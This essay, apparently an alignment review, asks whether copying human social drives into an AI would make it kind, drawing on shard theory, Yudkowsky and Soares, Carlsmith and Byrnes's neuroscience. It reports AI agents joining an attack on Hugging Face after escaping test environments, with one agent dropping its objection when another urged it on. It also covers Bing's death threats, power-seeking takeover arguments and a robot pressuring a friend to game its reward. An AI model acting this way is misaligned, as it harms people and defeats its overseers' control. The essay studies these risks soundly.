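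Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than this dispute suggests. Byrnes estimated that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified code, and Cannell called that reasonable. They also agree on the point that matters most for the transplant. When Byrnes asked in the comments whether a learner built without the circuits for anger or empathy could still, say, invent a better solar cell, Cannell said yes. His claim was that curiosity and empowerment are enough to make an AI powerful, and he expected such an AI to be unsafe unless its designers added something like empathy. He thought empathy was probably more fragile than curiosity and might be difficult to preserve as an AI became more capable.

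This greatly limits what Cannell's argument can show. If it is correct, the network would develop the child's ambition and curiosity even if the engineer forgot to copy them, but it would not develop her kindness. Learning about human goals from human culture would not make it kind either, since a learner can understand a goal without adopting it, as Byrnes's example of the ice cream queue showed.

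Cannell proposes building an AI that maximizes other people's empowerment instead of its own. He cites an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an artificial helper tried to keep as many options as possible open for another agent, without knowing what that agent wanted. When the helper planned far enough ahead, it opened a door and then moved aside so the other agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because the other agent would have had fewer options for a while after going in. Both helpers had the same objective, so the difference in behavior came from how far ahead they planned, which is a property of the learner.

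### Is shard theory a blank-slate theory?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in 2022 that shard theory revives the blank slate, the idea that people's minds get nearly all their content from experience. Pope and Turner include some inborn rewards, but Miller thinks the objection still applies because even the most radical defenders of the blank slate accepted a few, such as the taste of sugar. His evidence comes from behavior genetics, which uses twins and other relatives to estimate *heritability*, the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences.

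A 2015 meta-analysis covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. It found an average heritability of 0.49, and growing up in the same family usually made little difference. Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40% and cites studies that found some genetic influence on religiousness, sensitivity to injustice and vegetarianism. Heritability also tends to rise with age, and for intelligence it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller argues that heritability would fall with age if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience determined the rest.

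Pope rejects the label. When Filan raised the twin studies on AXRP, Pope said his starting guess for any trait would be half genes and half environment. He disputes how the genes act. Someone whose reward circuits respond strongly to sugar is likely to end up loving ice cream, although no gene specifies that love. He found religion harder to explain, but suggested that people's inborn circuits might give different amounts of reward for feeling awe, which would draw some people toward religion more than others.

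Pope's reply could also explain why heritability rises. A child who finds company slightly more rewarding than her brother does will seek out more of it, and years of different experience could widen a small inborn difference. Twin studies cannot distinguish this from inborn knowledge or values, because they measure how much genes matter, not how genes produce their effects. The studies do make it harder to believe that the inborn rewards are few and crude. An engineer might need a very exact copy of someone's rewards to reproduce that person's politics, but a rough copy could be enough to produce values within the human range.

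Genes may also change the learner itself, for example by altering how neurons first connect or how quickly a brain region learns. Mathematical ability is heritable, yet it is hard to see why evolution would have created a special reward for algebra. If genes affect values in this way too, two people with the same rewards and upbringing can grow up to want different things because they learn differently. An artificial network differs from a child far more than any two children differ, so Pope's best answer to Miller weakens the case that humanlike drives alone would give an AI humanlike values.

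### How shards combine

Shard theory is better at describing how single influences form than what a whole collection of them will do. Udell compares the larger shards in an adult to parties negotiating a policy that each can accept. He thinks moral philosophy may work like this, as people search for a principle that fits all their intuitions. In cases where they have no intuitions, nothing determines what the principle will imply.

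In *ricraz's shortform*, AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that advocates of the theory have neglected its most interesting question, how a rational agent emerges from a collection of shards. In his example, ordinary concern for other people's welfare can develop into a strict utilitarianism that judges everything by its consequences. An AI that developed this way might look much like the ruthless planner that Byrnes fears, even though every shard started out harmless.

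Pope once thought that shards would make every bargain that benefited them all, which would turn the learner into something close to a perfectly consistent maximizer. By 2023 he thought this would take far too much computation, because the learner would have to predict all the situations it might meet and work out which shards would be active in each. That is a good reason to doubt that a learner would ever become perfectly consistent, but an AI could be dangerous long before that.

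Udell points out that shard theory also has no good explanation for why people get better with age at recognizing their past mistakes, sometimes years afterwards and without any new punishment, because inborn reward circuits have no access to this kind of understanding. In 2022 Udell thought the theory would probably fail, though he saw little support for its rivals either.

Pope was more confident. In 2023 he told Filan that OpenAI's use of human feedback to train its GPT models was quite similar to the basic way humans acquire values, and that this made him more optimistic. Three years later, OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Shard theory can describe why one of the agents raised an objection and then dropped it. On this account, thinking about the harm activated a scruple, and another agent's urging activated something stronger. But the theory could have described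 a refusal just as easily. A test of it would be to predict, from a network's history of rewards, which influence will be stronger in a situation new to the network.

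## The case that small differences in the learner give alien values

Contrary to what shard theory predicts, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think human kindness depends on so many details of the human mind that a learner with a different design would probably develop something else. In an AI powerful enough to remake the world, values even slightly different from human kindness could be disastrous.

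### The detached lever

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued against the idea that people could make an AI kind by raising it in a loving family. He compared it to a scene in an old science-fiction series, in which a captain pries off the lever that makes a captured alien ship dematerialize and takes it home, and from then on his own ship can dematerialize too. Yudkowsky called this mistake the detached lever fallacy, because a lever does nothing without the machinery it controls. Parental love likewise makes a child kind only by acting on machinery that evolution put there.

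Yudkowsky thinks people overlook the machinery because every child has it, while upbringings vary. Yet responding to one's surroundings takes more machinery than having a fixed trait. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs everything a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and trigger the growth. Children also do more than copy what they hear. If the adults around them speak a makeshift mixture of languages, the children turn it into a language with a full grammar.

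Yudkowsky was arguing against people who wanted to supply only the upbringing. The engineer in the transplant also supplies the child's drives, which are a good part of the missing machinery. But a drive can also be a detached lever, with an effect that depends on machinery the engineer hasn't supplied. The reward for a friend's smile turns into friendship in the child because of what her brain does with rewards, and the engineer has not copied her brain.

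Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would have to write any humanlike reaction, such as resentment at having low status, into an AI line by line. That assumption now looks wrong, because language models have picked up hostile reactions from human text. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, made death threats that nobody had programmed. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* cites those threats as a case where a model may not have generalized as a person would. The chatbot had acquired a human reaction without the conditions that produce it in people, which is roughly what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

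### Drives or learner?

Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, gives several reasons to doubt that an AI would become kind by growing up among people who rewarded kindness. He argues both that an AI will not have people's inborn rewards, which is a claim about its drives, and that it would turn even those rewards into different values, which is a claim about the learner. Critics often treat the two claims as one. Soares writes that a real AI will have different incentives in training, but that it would be liable to respond differently even to the same ones.

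Kindness presumably helped our ancestors have more children by making alliances easier to form. Soares points out that a reputation for honesty, or a mind that others found easy to read, could have done the same. Even a species that took on some of its allies' goals would have to settle how much weight to give them, how long to be patient and what to count as cheating. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes hypothetical aliens who were good at mathematics before they began living in large groups. They might care about relatives according to the exact share of genes they had in common, and never develop sympathy that could extend to anyone, related or not.

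These are good reasons not to expect kindness from a process that merely resembles evolution, but an engineer who copies human drives is not rerunning evolution. In the comments on *Niceness is unnatural*, a reviewer of most of the shard theory posts argued that the accidents of human prehistory matter only because of the minds they produced. Someone who understood how those minds work could reproduce their kindness without recreating the food shortages that shaped them.

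The book's comparison of evolution with AI training has the same limitation. Evolution "trained" people to reproduce, yet few try to have as many children as possible. In the supplement, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…* describes an online poll that offered people the following deal: for one dollar, a million children would each be born with one of the respondent's chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of about 21,739 children. Nearly half of the more than 1,500 respondents said no. The supplement cautions against taking the poll too seriously, since the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and the offer came from a "shady superbeing".

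A better poll would still not isolate the effect of the learner. Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 2* that evolution influenced people's desires in two steps, first by giving them drives and then through what each person learned from those drives. Values could go wrong at either step. Byrnes expects AI programmers to write the reward function themselves, which leaves only the second step, the one that the claim about the learner concerns. He thinks one step is probably better than two, but adds that nobody yet knows what reward function to write.

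### What the learner might change

Soares's main example is empathy, such as wincing when you see someone drop a rock on their toe. Soares finds it plausible that people model one another with the same machinery they use to model themselves. *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that our ancestors needed to predict their rivals and allies, and that the easiest way was to use their own brains as a template. In this account, pretending to be someone else was never fully separate from their own feelings, so imagining another's pain hurt a little.

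Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's connections during training, can't take the same shortcut, because the network does not start with a brain like those of the people around it. The network has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. Even if the engineer gave the robot's network a pain signal of its own, the network might learn to predict accurately when the friend is hurt without connecting that knowledge to its own pain. Unlike the child, it would then not wince when the friend is hurt.

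This argument relies on a theory of empathy that Soares offers as a hypothesis. Byrnes replied in the comments that engineers who understood the drives behind niceness could adapt them to an AI instead of copying them exactly. The shard theory reviewer answered that if kindness requires modeling oneself and others with the same circuits, then AI designers know one thing they need to build. Machine learning also tends to find easy shortcuts, and sharing circuits in this way may be one of them. Soares's example therefore identifies something that a careless attempt to give an AI human drives would leave out, but it does not show that a careful attempt would fail.

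The book also makes a more general argument, which starts from how training produces wants. *The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement, begins with a thermostat that keeps a house between 70 and 74°F. If its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater forever. Some wasps are hardly more flexible. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp leave a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checked inside. When he moved the cricket a few inches, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again. He could repeat this forty times, although a wasp from another colony caught on after two or three. A beaver can probably do better, by noticing a leak in its dam and trying different ways to stop it.

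At each stage the animal copes with more kinds of obstacles, because it relies less on fixed routines and more on predicting the effects of its actions. Likewise, a driver who has learned the street map can plan a new route, unlike one who has only memorized a series of turns. Evolution and AI training both reinforce whatever works, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect both to produce systems that pursue outcomes more and more persistently.

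This explains why a trained AI would want something, but not what it would want. In the book's example, developers train an AI to paint a barn red. It may come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks from its owner, bright colors or, most likely, a mixture of many such things, all of which get the barn painted. If the AI later becomes more intelligent or gains control over its surroundings, the balance among these preferences may shift, and it may stop painting barns. Udell found such a mixture hopeful because some of the motives would be humanlike. Yudkowsky and Soares think the other motives could end up determining what the AI does.

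An AI might also discard a drive it was given. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that people explore because they enjoy it, while another kind of mind could simply estimate how useful new information would be. Such a mind would not need to enjoy exploring, any more than drivers need a pill that makes them love opening car doors. Even an AI that began with curiosity might replace it with this more efficient calculation. The paper agrees with Jacob Cannell that any capable learner will investigate its surroundings, but denies that the learner must enjoy doing so.

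The same chapter contains a reason to think that a copied drive for kindness might last. It describes an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes and would refuse to start pursuing happiness instead, because there would then be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, a network that had come to value its friend's happiness for its own sake would refuse to give up that value. Either system could safely discard only what it treated as a means to something else.

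Soares thinks an AI might still lose its kindness by reflecting on it. The robot might notice that it is nice to people smiling in front of its camera but indifferent to people far away. It could resolve the inconsistency by caring about everyone or by caring about no one. Soares compares this to a person who enjoys sneering at opponents but has a slight doubt about it, and gives it up on reflection. The stronger motive doesn't always win, so a small difference in how a mind settles its conflicts could have a large effect on the values it ends up with. The shard theory reviewer replied that an agent that already endorses its altruism will avoid any resolution it can see would destroy that altruism, but agreed that getting an agent to endorse a value in this way is probably difficult.

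### From "could" to "would"

All this makes it credible that a child and a network could get different values from the same drives, but it does not show that they would. Many different motives would lead an agent to paint a barn, but training does not pick among them at random, so their number is little evidence of which one it will favor. Yudkowsky and Soares also need evidence that the result is sensitive to the particular differences between a brain and a network. One commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* asked Soares for this argument, and another thought that experiments could now settle the matter.

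People are the only available test of how small differences in the learner affect values, and the evidence is mixed. Pope cited blind people and people with a single brain hemisphere, who have recognizably human values. *Human Values Are Contingent* points out how much values vary among ordinary people, which is discouraging for an engineer who needs a repeatable result. But it also predicts that a large majority of people would press a button to stop all life on Earth from dying. Human variation is therefore better evidence that small differences affect politics or religion than that they affect concern for other people's survival. Even so, evidence about people can't rule out that small differences would have a larger effect in a network.

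Researchers disagree about how far an AI's values would be from human ones. Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that people's goals include spreading their genes, the future would not be particularly good. The AI researcher Paul Christiano finds it plausible that AIs will be at least somewhat nice, as people are somewhat nice to animals. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with him, and the discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* describes the dispute as unresolved.

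The harm also depends on how much power the AI has. A robot that cared about its friend's happiness, and slightly more about smiles, could be a pleasant companion for years. If it could redesign the world, it might replace people with something that smiled more reliably. Intense pursuit of a slightly wrong goal can produce a world that people would find worthless, a problem that people who worry about AI call the fragility of value. Even a learner that came close to human values might not come close enough to avoid this.

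### How close do the values have to be?

Byrnes shares Yudkowsky's view that a future AI will be dangerously misaligned unless someone invents better methods, but he thinks there is more room for error than Yudkowsky does. In *Foom & Doom 2* he distinguishes preferences about how the world ends up from preferences about what happens along the way. A superintelligence would need some preferences about outcomes to achieve much. Byrnes thinks it could also want to be a good friend, and could put all its intelligence into being one instead of looking for loopholes. Such an AI might gain power and then hand it to people, or wait for humanity to deliberate about the future, so its designers would not have to specify the ideal world in advance.

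A commenter objected that such preferences might not last, because an AI that refused to commit murder might still build a successor that would, much as someone disgusted by insects is happy to let another person pick them up. Byrnes answered that anyone who builds a robot to murder you is still being a bad friend, but he was not sure that this sense of responsibility would hold up under further reflection.

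In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) summarizes the book's argument in three steps: training gives AIs a tangle of strange drives, the world they most want will therefore have no value to humans, and a superintelligence will be able to get it. He partly doubts the first step. Evolution couldn't make people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had that concept. Language models, by contrast, learn human concepts such as honesty early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives.

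But his main reply applies even if the motives are strange. Developers need an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, not one that they would trust to rule the universe. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing cats in photographs, where image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use on new pictures. He also imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty", which produces honest behavior in training but differs from honesty in certain other cases. Whether that AI is safe depends on what it does when it could cause serious harm. If the robot's network developed a similar variant of friendship, its values would differ from the child's, but it might still never hurt the friend.

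This reply depends on good behavior carrying over from safe situations to dangerous ones. In November 2025, Carlsmith was reassured by how well it had carried over so far, and knew of no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens the reassurance about good behavior, because the agents misbehaved badly once they got out of their test environments. It gives less reason to worry about strange goals, because cheating on tasks and acquiring resources are aims that people recognize.

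Humanlike values would not guarantee safety. Carlsmith points out that the classic argument for expecting an AI takeover applies even to an AI with perfect long-term goals, because it too could achieve more with more power. Byrnes still sees an advantage in imitating people. He reasons in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AIs probably can too. Carlsmith accepts that strange motives make an AI's behavior harder to predict, and he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such an AI once it is smarter than people.

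## How an inborn reward finds its target among learned concepts

All three views assume that inborn rewards come to act on things a child has learned, such as who her friend is and whether that friend is sad. It isn't obvious how, since inborn circuits have no direct access to learned concepts. The three-year-old's concept of her friend formed long after genes had laid out her reward circuits, and the same concept would have formed elsewhere in another child's cortex. Marblestone's essay in *Asterisk* treats this as a version of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. *Grounding* here means linking a learned internal pattern to the thing it stands for, so that an inborn circuit can respond to it.

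### Why genes cannot point to a concept

Turner, who developed shard theory with Pope, set out the difficulty in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose an engineer wants an AI to value trees. Even if the AI will learn a humanlike concept of a tree, before training the engineer can't write code that will find that concept, because nobody knows which connections will encode it. Turner argues that genes face the same obstacle, so they cannot specify a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death, family or being cheated.

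Sensory nerves, unlike learned concepts, are in predictable places, so genes could connect the nerve cells leaving the eye to a circuit that detects a cute face and triggers reward.

Turner argues that an inborn circuit could not find the concept of a person by its location, even if concepts usually form in predictable places relative to one another, with edges in one visual area, shapes in the next and people a little further on. People blind from birth have a dramatically different arrangement of brain areas, so a circuit wired to the usual location would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about other people. This is a good argument against a fixed location, but Turner concedes that evolution might have found some other kind of detector. He put the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to Richard Ngo, and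 then lowered it to 3%. He lowered it partly because of an old dispute about chicks, which peck without being taught. Kuo's research had traced the pecking to movements that chicks develop inside the egg, so calling it innate had hidden part of the explanation.

If Turner is right, human drives must be simpler signals rather than a list of things to care about. Much of what people value must then come from how the brain learns from those signals.

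### Signals from the body

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, objected in the comments on Turner's post that evolution could build on older chemical control circuits, which organisms without nervous systems used to seek food and avoid danger. When the cortex evolved, Kulveit argues, evolution connected it to these circuits through *interoception*, the sense of the state of one's own body. The cortex learns to predict bodily signals such as hunger, so its concepts of food and danger are tied to those signals as they form. He thinks anyone can check this by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, which sets off the body's fear response.

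Turner agreed that the post should have discussed the older circuits, but asked for evidence that those circuits gave genes access to abstract concepts. Kulveit's example isn't such evidence, because it shows only that an adult's thought can trigger fear, not how it came to do so. Turner also doubted that bodily signals would do much to explain love for one's family, though relatives are usually close enough for a child to see and hear them.

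Turner and Kulveit disagree partly about what counts as access. Turner denies that genes can wire a circuit to a concept in advance, while Kulveit thinks genes can set up a system in which learning makes the connection, and both could be right. On Kulveit's account, the transplant would also require the network to have something like bodily signals and learn to predict them.

### Detectors that supply the first examples

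Another commenter on Turner's post suggested how learning could make the connection. A crude inborn detector has to pick out the right thing only early on, when the learner has few concepts that could be confused with it. The commenter's main example was *filial imprinting*, in which a newly hatched chick learns whom to follow. The detector responds to something large that moves and stays nearby, which is normally a parent. The chick learns what its parent looks like, and eventually follows only the parent or a very good imitation. If a human or a glider is there instead at the right time, the chick can imprint on that.

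Such mistakes are good evidence for a crude detector, since an inborn picture of a hen would prevent them. Turner replied that imprinting relies on things the chick can see, so it doesn't explain how a circuit could find a concept like being cheated. It is also unclear how the bond lasts as the bird's concepts change. In a discussion under *Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes wondered whether an adolescent goose switches to a drive for the company of familiar geese, but called this casual speculation.

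Human newborns have a well-established preference for looking at faces. Marblestone attributes such early reactions to the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain that detects faces, movement and threats before the cortex has learned what a face is. Byrnes isn't certain that the detectors are there and distrusts the methods of some of the research. He thinks they respond to simple patterns of blobs and motion, so that a spider detector also fires at centipedes and misses a spider that sits still. The preference for faces only determines where a baby looks and doesn't make her care how anyone feels.

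Still, directing attention can strongly affect what a learner picks up. One commenter noted that recent research points to an inborn tendency to notice the shapes of snakes and spiders, which makes people more likely to develop a fear of them, whereas psychologists once thought the fear itself was inborn. Marblestone describes a computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) that builds up concepts in a similar way. It starts by detecting events in which one object makes another move, and labels the mover as a hand. With a built-in face detector that draws attention to the eyes, it can then learn to tell where people are looking, because eyes tend to turn toward hands. The model suggests that a learner can build on crude detectors without having a cortex, though it doesn't show that babies learn this way.

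The detector's signal might act as a reward, so that the chick develops a concept of its mother because the concept helps it get more reward, as shard theory would predict. Or the signal might label the concept, so that other inborn circuits can respond to it later. An engineer could copy the reward version by adding a reward to almost any reinforcement learner. Labeling would need extra machinery, and Byrnes has proposed what it might be.

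### How a thought comes to trigger a reaction

Byrnes published the proposal in 2024, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, and last revised it in May 2026. It begins with the fact that people react to things they can't sense. Someone who is told a spider is behind them may shudder before turning around.

Byrnes explains this with *learned predictors*, which he places mainly in the striatum and the amygdala. Each one receives signals from many parts of the cortex and learns to predict one brainstem reaction, such as goosebumps or a racing heart. A simple rule for this kind of learning is

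p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Δwᵢ = η(s − p)xᵢ

where xᵢ is how active concept i is, wᵢ is the strength of its connection to the predictor, p is the prediction, s is the actual signal from the brainstem and η is the learning rate. Each time the prediction is wrong, the connections from the active concepts change a little (by Δwᵢ).

This would get around Turner's obstacle, because genes wouldn't have to specify where the concept of a spider will form. The predictor has connections to many concepts, and experience strengthens the useful connections. The prediction can also trigger the reaction. Once the child has learned that a certain voice means her friend is coming, hearing it on the stairs can set off the reaction she would have to the friend's face.

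Marblestone says Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of these predictors. Some indirect support comes from fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that send signals to different compartments of a learning center called the mushroom body. This suggests that a brain can use many separate training signals, though a fly's brain is very different from a child's.

A commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* objected that the predictors would learn too much, and asked why people don't become afraid of exercise bikes after a spider lands on one in a dark basement. Byrnes replied that they do, very slightly. One fright is only a little evidence that the bike, the basement or the lighting predicts danger, so it would take several such frights on bikes in different places to produce a noticeable fear. Encounters with harmless bikes would then weaken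 that fear, an effect psychologists call extinction. Decades of research on conditioning support the general idea that reactions spread to whatever predicts them, but it is less certain that Byrnes has the right circuits.

### Reading a friend's feelings

A child can react to someone without any signal of how that person feels. If she has a strict aunt, a predictor that uses sights and sounds will make the child tense when the aunt arrives, even if the aunt is cheerful. But an inborn circuit that rewards the child for a friend's pleasure needs information about the friend's feelings. Byrnes proposes that this information comes from the child's concepts of her own feelings.

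He calls the mechanism an *interoceptive concept finder*. This learned predictor receives the cortex's concepts of bodily feelings and learns only while the child pays attention to her own body. When she eats ice cream, her brainstem produces a pleasure signal, and her cortex represents the resulting feeling. After enough treats, the concept finder connects her concept of pleasure to the signal. She also notices that she smiles when she is pleased, so her concepts of smiling and pleasure become associated.

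Then her friend smiles. Inborn detectors for faces and voices trigger what Byrnes calls the *social attention reflex*, which turns her attention to the friend and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own body. During that moment, her concept of pleasure doesn't have to match what she is feeling, so seeing the smile can weakly activate it. The concept finder responds as it would to her own pleasure, but because the reflex has just fired, the steering subsystem treats the response as information about the friend.

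The concept finder must not learn at such moments, as a calculation with the rule above shows. Suppose η is 0.1, and the concept and the signal both have the value 1 whenever the child feels pleasure. After ten pleasures, the connection has grown from 0 to 0.65. If a friend's smile activates the concept at 0.3, the prediction is about 0.2. If the concept finder kept learning while the child felt nothing, a hundred smiles with no pleasures of her own in between would reduce the connection to about 0.26, and she would gradually stop responding to her friend's happiness. A network that learned from every event in the same way could lose its sympathy like this, even if an engineer had copied the drive perfectly.

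In Byrnes's account, another inborn circuit keeps track of whether the person is a friend or an enemy. For a friend, the signal of pleasure becomes a reward, which is the drive he calls Sympathy Reward. The reward is larger when the encounter feels important. The child's whole route from a face to an absent friend would then look like this:

| What happens to the child | How well supported it is |
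|---|---|
| As a newborn, she turns toward a face | Well established, though the exact circuit is uncertain |
| Her friend's voice on the stairs sets off a reaction before she sees anyone | Learning of this kind is well established; the proposed circuits are plausible |
| The concept finder connects her concept of pleasure to her own pleasure signal | Conjecture |
| Her friend smiles, and her brain briefly uses that concept for the friend's feelings | Conjecture |
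| Her friend's pleasure becomes a reward | Familiar from everyday life, but the circuit is conjecture |
| Twenty years later, the thought of her friend being happy abroad is rewarding too | Also familiar, but the explanation depends on all the steps above |

Byrnes's own confidence falls in roughly the same order. He regards the detectors and predictors as "rock-solid", feels "pretty good" about the concept finder, and calls his account of particular social drives speculative and oversimplified at best. He guesses that the concept finder is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, but says he doesn't really know. He suggests that researchers look for the social attention reflex by first locating an inborn face detector and then studying the cell groups it connects to, one at a time.

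The proposal also implies that inborn social drives respond directly only to feelings. The steering subsystem has signals for pain, warmth and goosebumps but none for a saxophone, so it can use the information that a friend is in pain but not that a friend is looking at a saxophone. A network built on this plan would therefore need feelings of its own, or a substitute for them, to respond to anyone else's.

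Byrnes thinks a single circuit produces both sympathy and the desire for approval. The circuit fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact with a child or starts a conversation with her, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. She therefore learns to want people to be pleased *with her*. Byrnes imagines Phoebe, who hardly reacts to people in the distance but reacts reliably to eye contact. Phoebe would grow up caring more about being liked and less about how others feel than someone with the same circuit who noticed everybody. If that is right, a difference in attention alone could change what a learner comes to value, even with an identical drive.

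One reader doubted that the thought "she's happy" has enough in common with feeling happy for the scheme to work. Byrnes replied that the thoughts "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are also different but share a concept, which is how people know that the same word fits both. The reader also asked why people don't reward themselves all day by pretending that their friends are happy. Byrnes answered that people can't simply choose to believe something they know is false. He said he had another reason for thinking that wishing a friend were happy doesn't activate the same concept, but he didn't want to discuss the details of brain algorithms in public, so nobody else can check that part of the argument.

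Another reader suggested, as a test, that if the concept finder needs regular practice, someone who saw no human faces for months might lose the ability to sympathize. Byrnes declined to make that prediction because adults can understand memories from decades earlier, which suggests that their concepts change little. His reply is reasonable, but it leaves the theory without an easy test in people.

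### What experiments have found

The best recent evidence about inborn social drives comes from mice. In the Harvard loneliness study mentioned earlier, *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), adult female siblings spent up to five days apart and were then watched for ten minutes after they met again. In all six strains, the isolated mice spent more time together than usual. The effect grew with the length of isolation, up to a limit at five days, and an hour together satisfied the need that had built up.

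The researchers then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus. One group of neurons was active while a mouse was alone and stopped firing when another mouse arrived. A separate group was active during reunions. Food, unfamiliar females, pups and being held up by the tail did not produce the same patterns. When Liu and colleagues used light to activate the first group in ten mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. In another test, eight mice avoided the chamber where the light switched these neurons on, which suggests that the mice found the activation unpleasant. Inhibiting the neurons before a reunion made isolated mice less eager for contact.

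These experiments show that the neurons help cause the behavior, which is strong evidence that the steering subsystem contains a social drive. But the experiments don't show how a drive reaches a learned concept. Mice need touch to tell that they have company, and restoring sight in a strain that goes blind didn't change its response to isolation. Touch signals reach the brain by routes that genes can specify, so this drive could work without any concept of a friend.

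The drive for social contact may not depend on a single circuit. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* describes preoptic neurons that become active when female mice meet after three days alone. Temporarily silencing these neurons reduced sniffing, ultrasonic calls and mounting, but destroying them reduced only mounting, perhaps because other neurons took over the other two behaviors. The drive also interacts with other bodily needs. The review *Balancing acts* reports that injections of leptin, a hormone from fat tissue that affects appetite, increase social contact in mice.

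Being alone also doesn't always make an animal want company. Grammer, Dryer and colleagues (2026), in *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice*, found that long isolation made juvenile mice less interested in others and more afraid of them. An engineer who copied only a signal that rises the longer an animal is alone would not reproduce this effect.

Prairie voles are closer to the child's situation because they bond with particular mates and companions, whom they have to learn to recognize. *Acute partner loss enhances social motivation and nucleus accumbens dopamine release* (Komatsu, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that voles separated from such partners became more motivated to seek company and released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Losing an individual they have learned to recognize therefore affects the voles'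 reward system, but the experiment doesn't show how that individual became linked to reward.

The evidence for the last step, reward at another's relief, comes from rats that free trapped companions. In earlier experiments, rats helped only members of their own group, but they could play together afterwards, so the helper might have wanted company. Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping*, prevented any contact after the release. The rats still opened the door, and they helped strangers from another group as often as members of their own group. They also helped when the researchers suppressed activity in the nucleus accumbens.

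So the prospect of company can't be the only reason rats help. But they may not be responding to a concept of the other rat's feelings. Byrnes suggested, in discussing earlier experiments of this kind, that a contented rat might make a particular squeak that other rats find rewarding from birth. In that case, the helper would need only an inborn detector for the squeak.

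## Rebuilding that connection in an artificial network

If rats help because they like the squeak of a contented rat, an engineer could copy their drive with a microphone and a fixed detector for that sound. The child's drive responds to the thought of a friend's pleasure, so to copy it the engineer has to find whatever in the robot's network represents that pleasure and connect it to the code that gives reward.

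In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes divides this job into three parts. The network needs concepts of human emotions that code outside it can read. It must use those concepts when it encounters or thinks about people, and the concepts must then trigger reward. Byrnes sees three possible methods for the first part.

### Three ways to make a concept readable

Engineers could copy the biological method by giving the AI humanlike emotions and a version of the brain's concept finder. The AI might then have trouble recognizing any emotion the engineers left out. Byrnes worries, for example, that an AI without spite could not briefly simulate a spiteful person, so he considers including spite at a very low level or only during training.

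Alternatively, the AI could learn about emotions by watching people, perhaps on YouTube. Engineers would then use interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, to find and label the AI's concepts of emotion. The AI would not need to feel pleasure itself. Byrnes leans toward this method but isn't sure it would be enough. He thinks his own pride in honesty grew out of a delight in understanding. If such pride develops that way, it may develop only in an AI that feels a similar delight.

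Engineers could also write the concepts by hand, which is roughly what many evolutionary psychologists think genes do for people. Byrnes suspects this idea is incoherent. A programmer can easily list emotions, but a concept of embarrassment is useful only if it connects to blushing, forgotten names and many other things. The network has to learn those connections.

All three methods would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions and moods. Nobody has one, and Byrnes doesn't know how to get one soon. He thinks a complete wiring diagram of a human brain might make such a model possible, though interpreting the diagram would take a great deal of work.

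Byrnes's only idea for the other two parts of the job is to imitate biology. The designers would set up situations in which the AI attends to people, and might reward it for doing so. Videos could teach it sympathy, but it would need live conversation to learn a desire for approval, because the people in a video don't react to the viewer. Engineers could use a video classifier to decide whose approval the AI cares about, whereas parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire. An AI built by the interpretability method would therefore still borrow drives and habits of attention from the brain, but not the cortex's way of learning.

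### The updating dilemma

Labeling a concept isn't enough, because the network keeps learning afterward. Byrnes calls the resulting problem the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". He uses "visceral reaction" to mean an immediate sense, learned from some built-in signal, that something is good or bad.

Suppose the engineers find a pattern of activity in the robot's network that occurs when its friend is pleased. They train a detector to recognize the pattern, using her reports of whether she is pleased as the correct answers. If they keep retraining the detector, it will increasingly match her reports, including those in which she says she is pleased only because the robot has pressed her to. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimizes for it.

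If the engineers stop retraining the detector, it stays the same while the network changes. A year later, the robot may have learned to distinguish delight from politeness, and the pattern the detector responds to may now stand only for politeness. The robot would then get its reward for making the friend polite.

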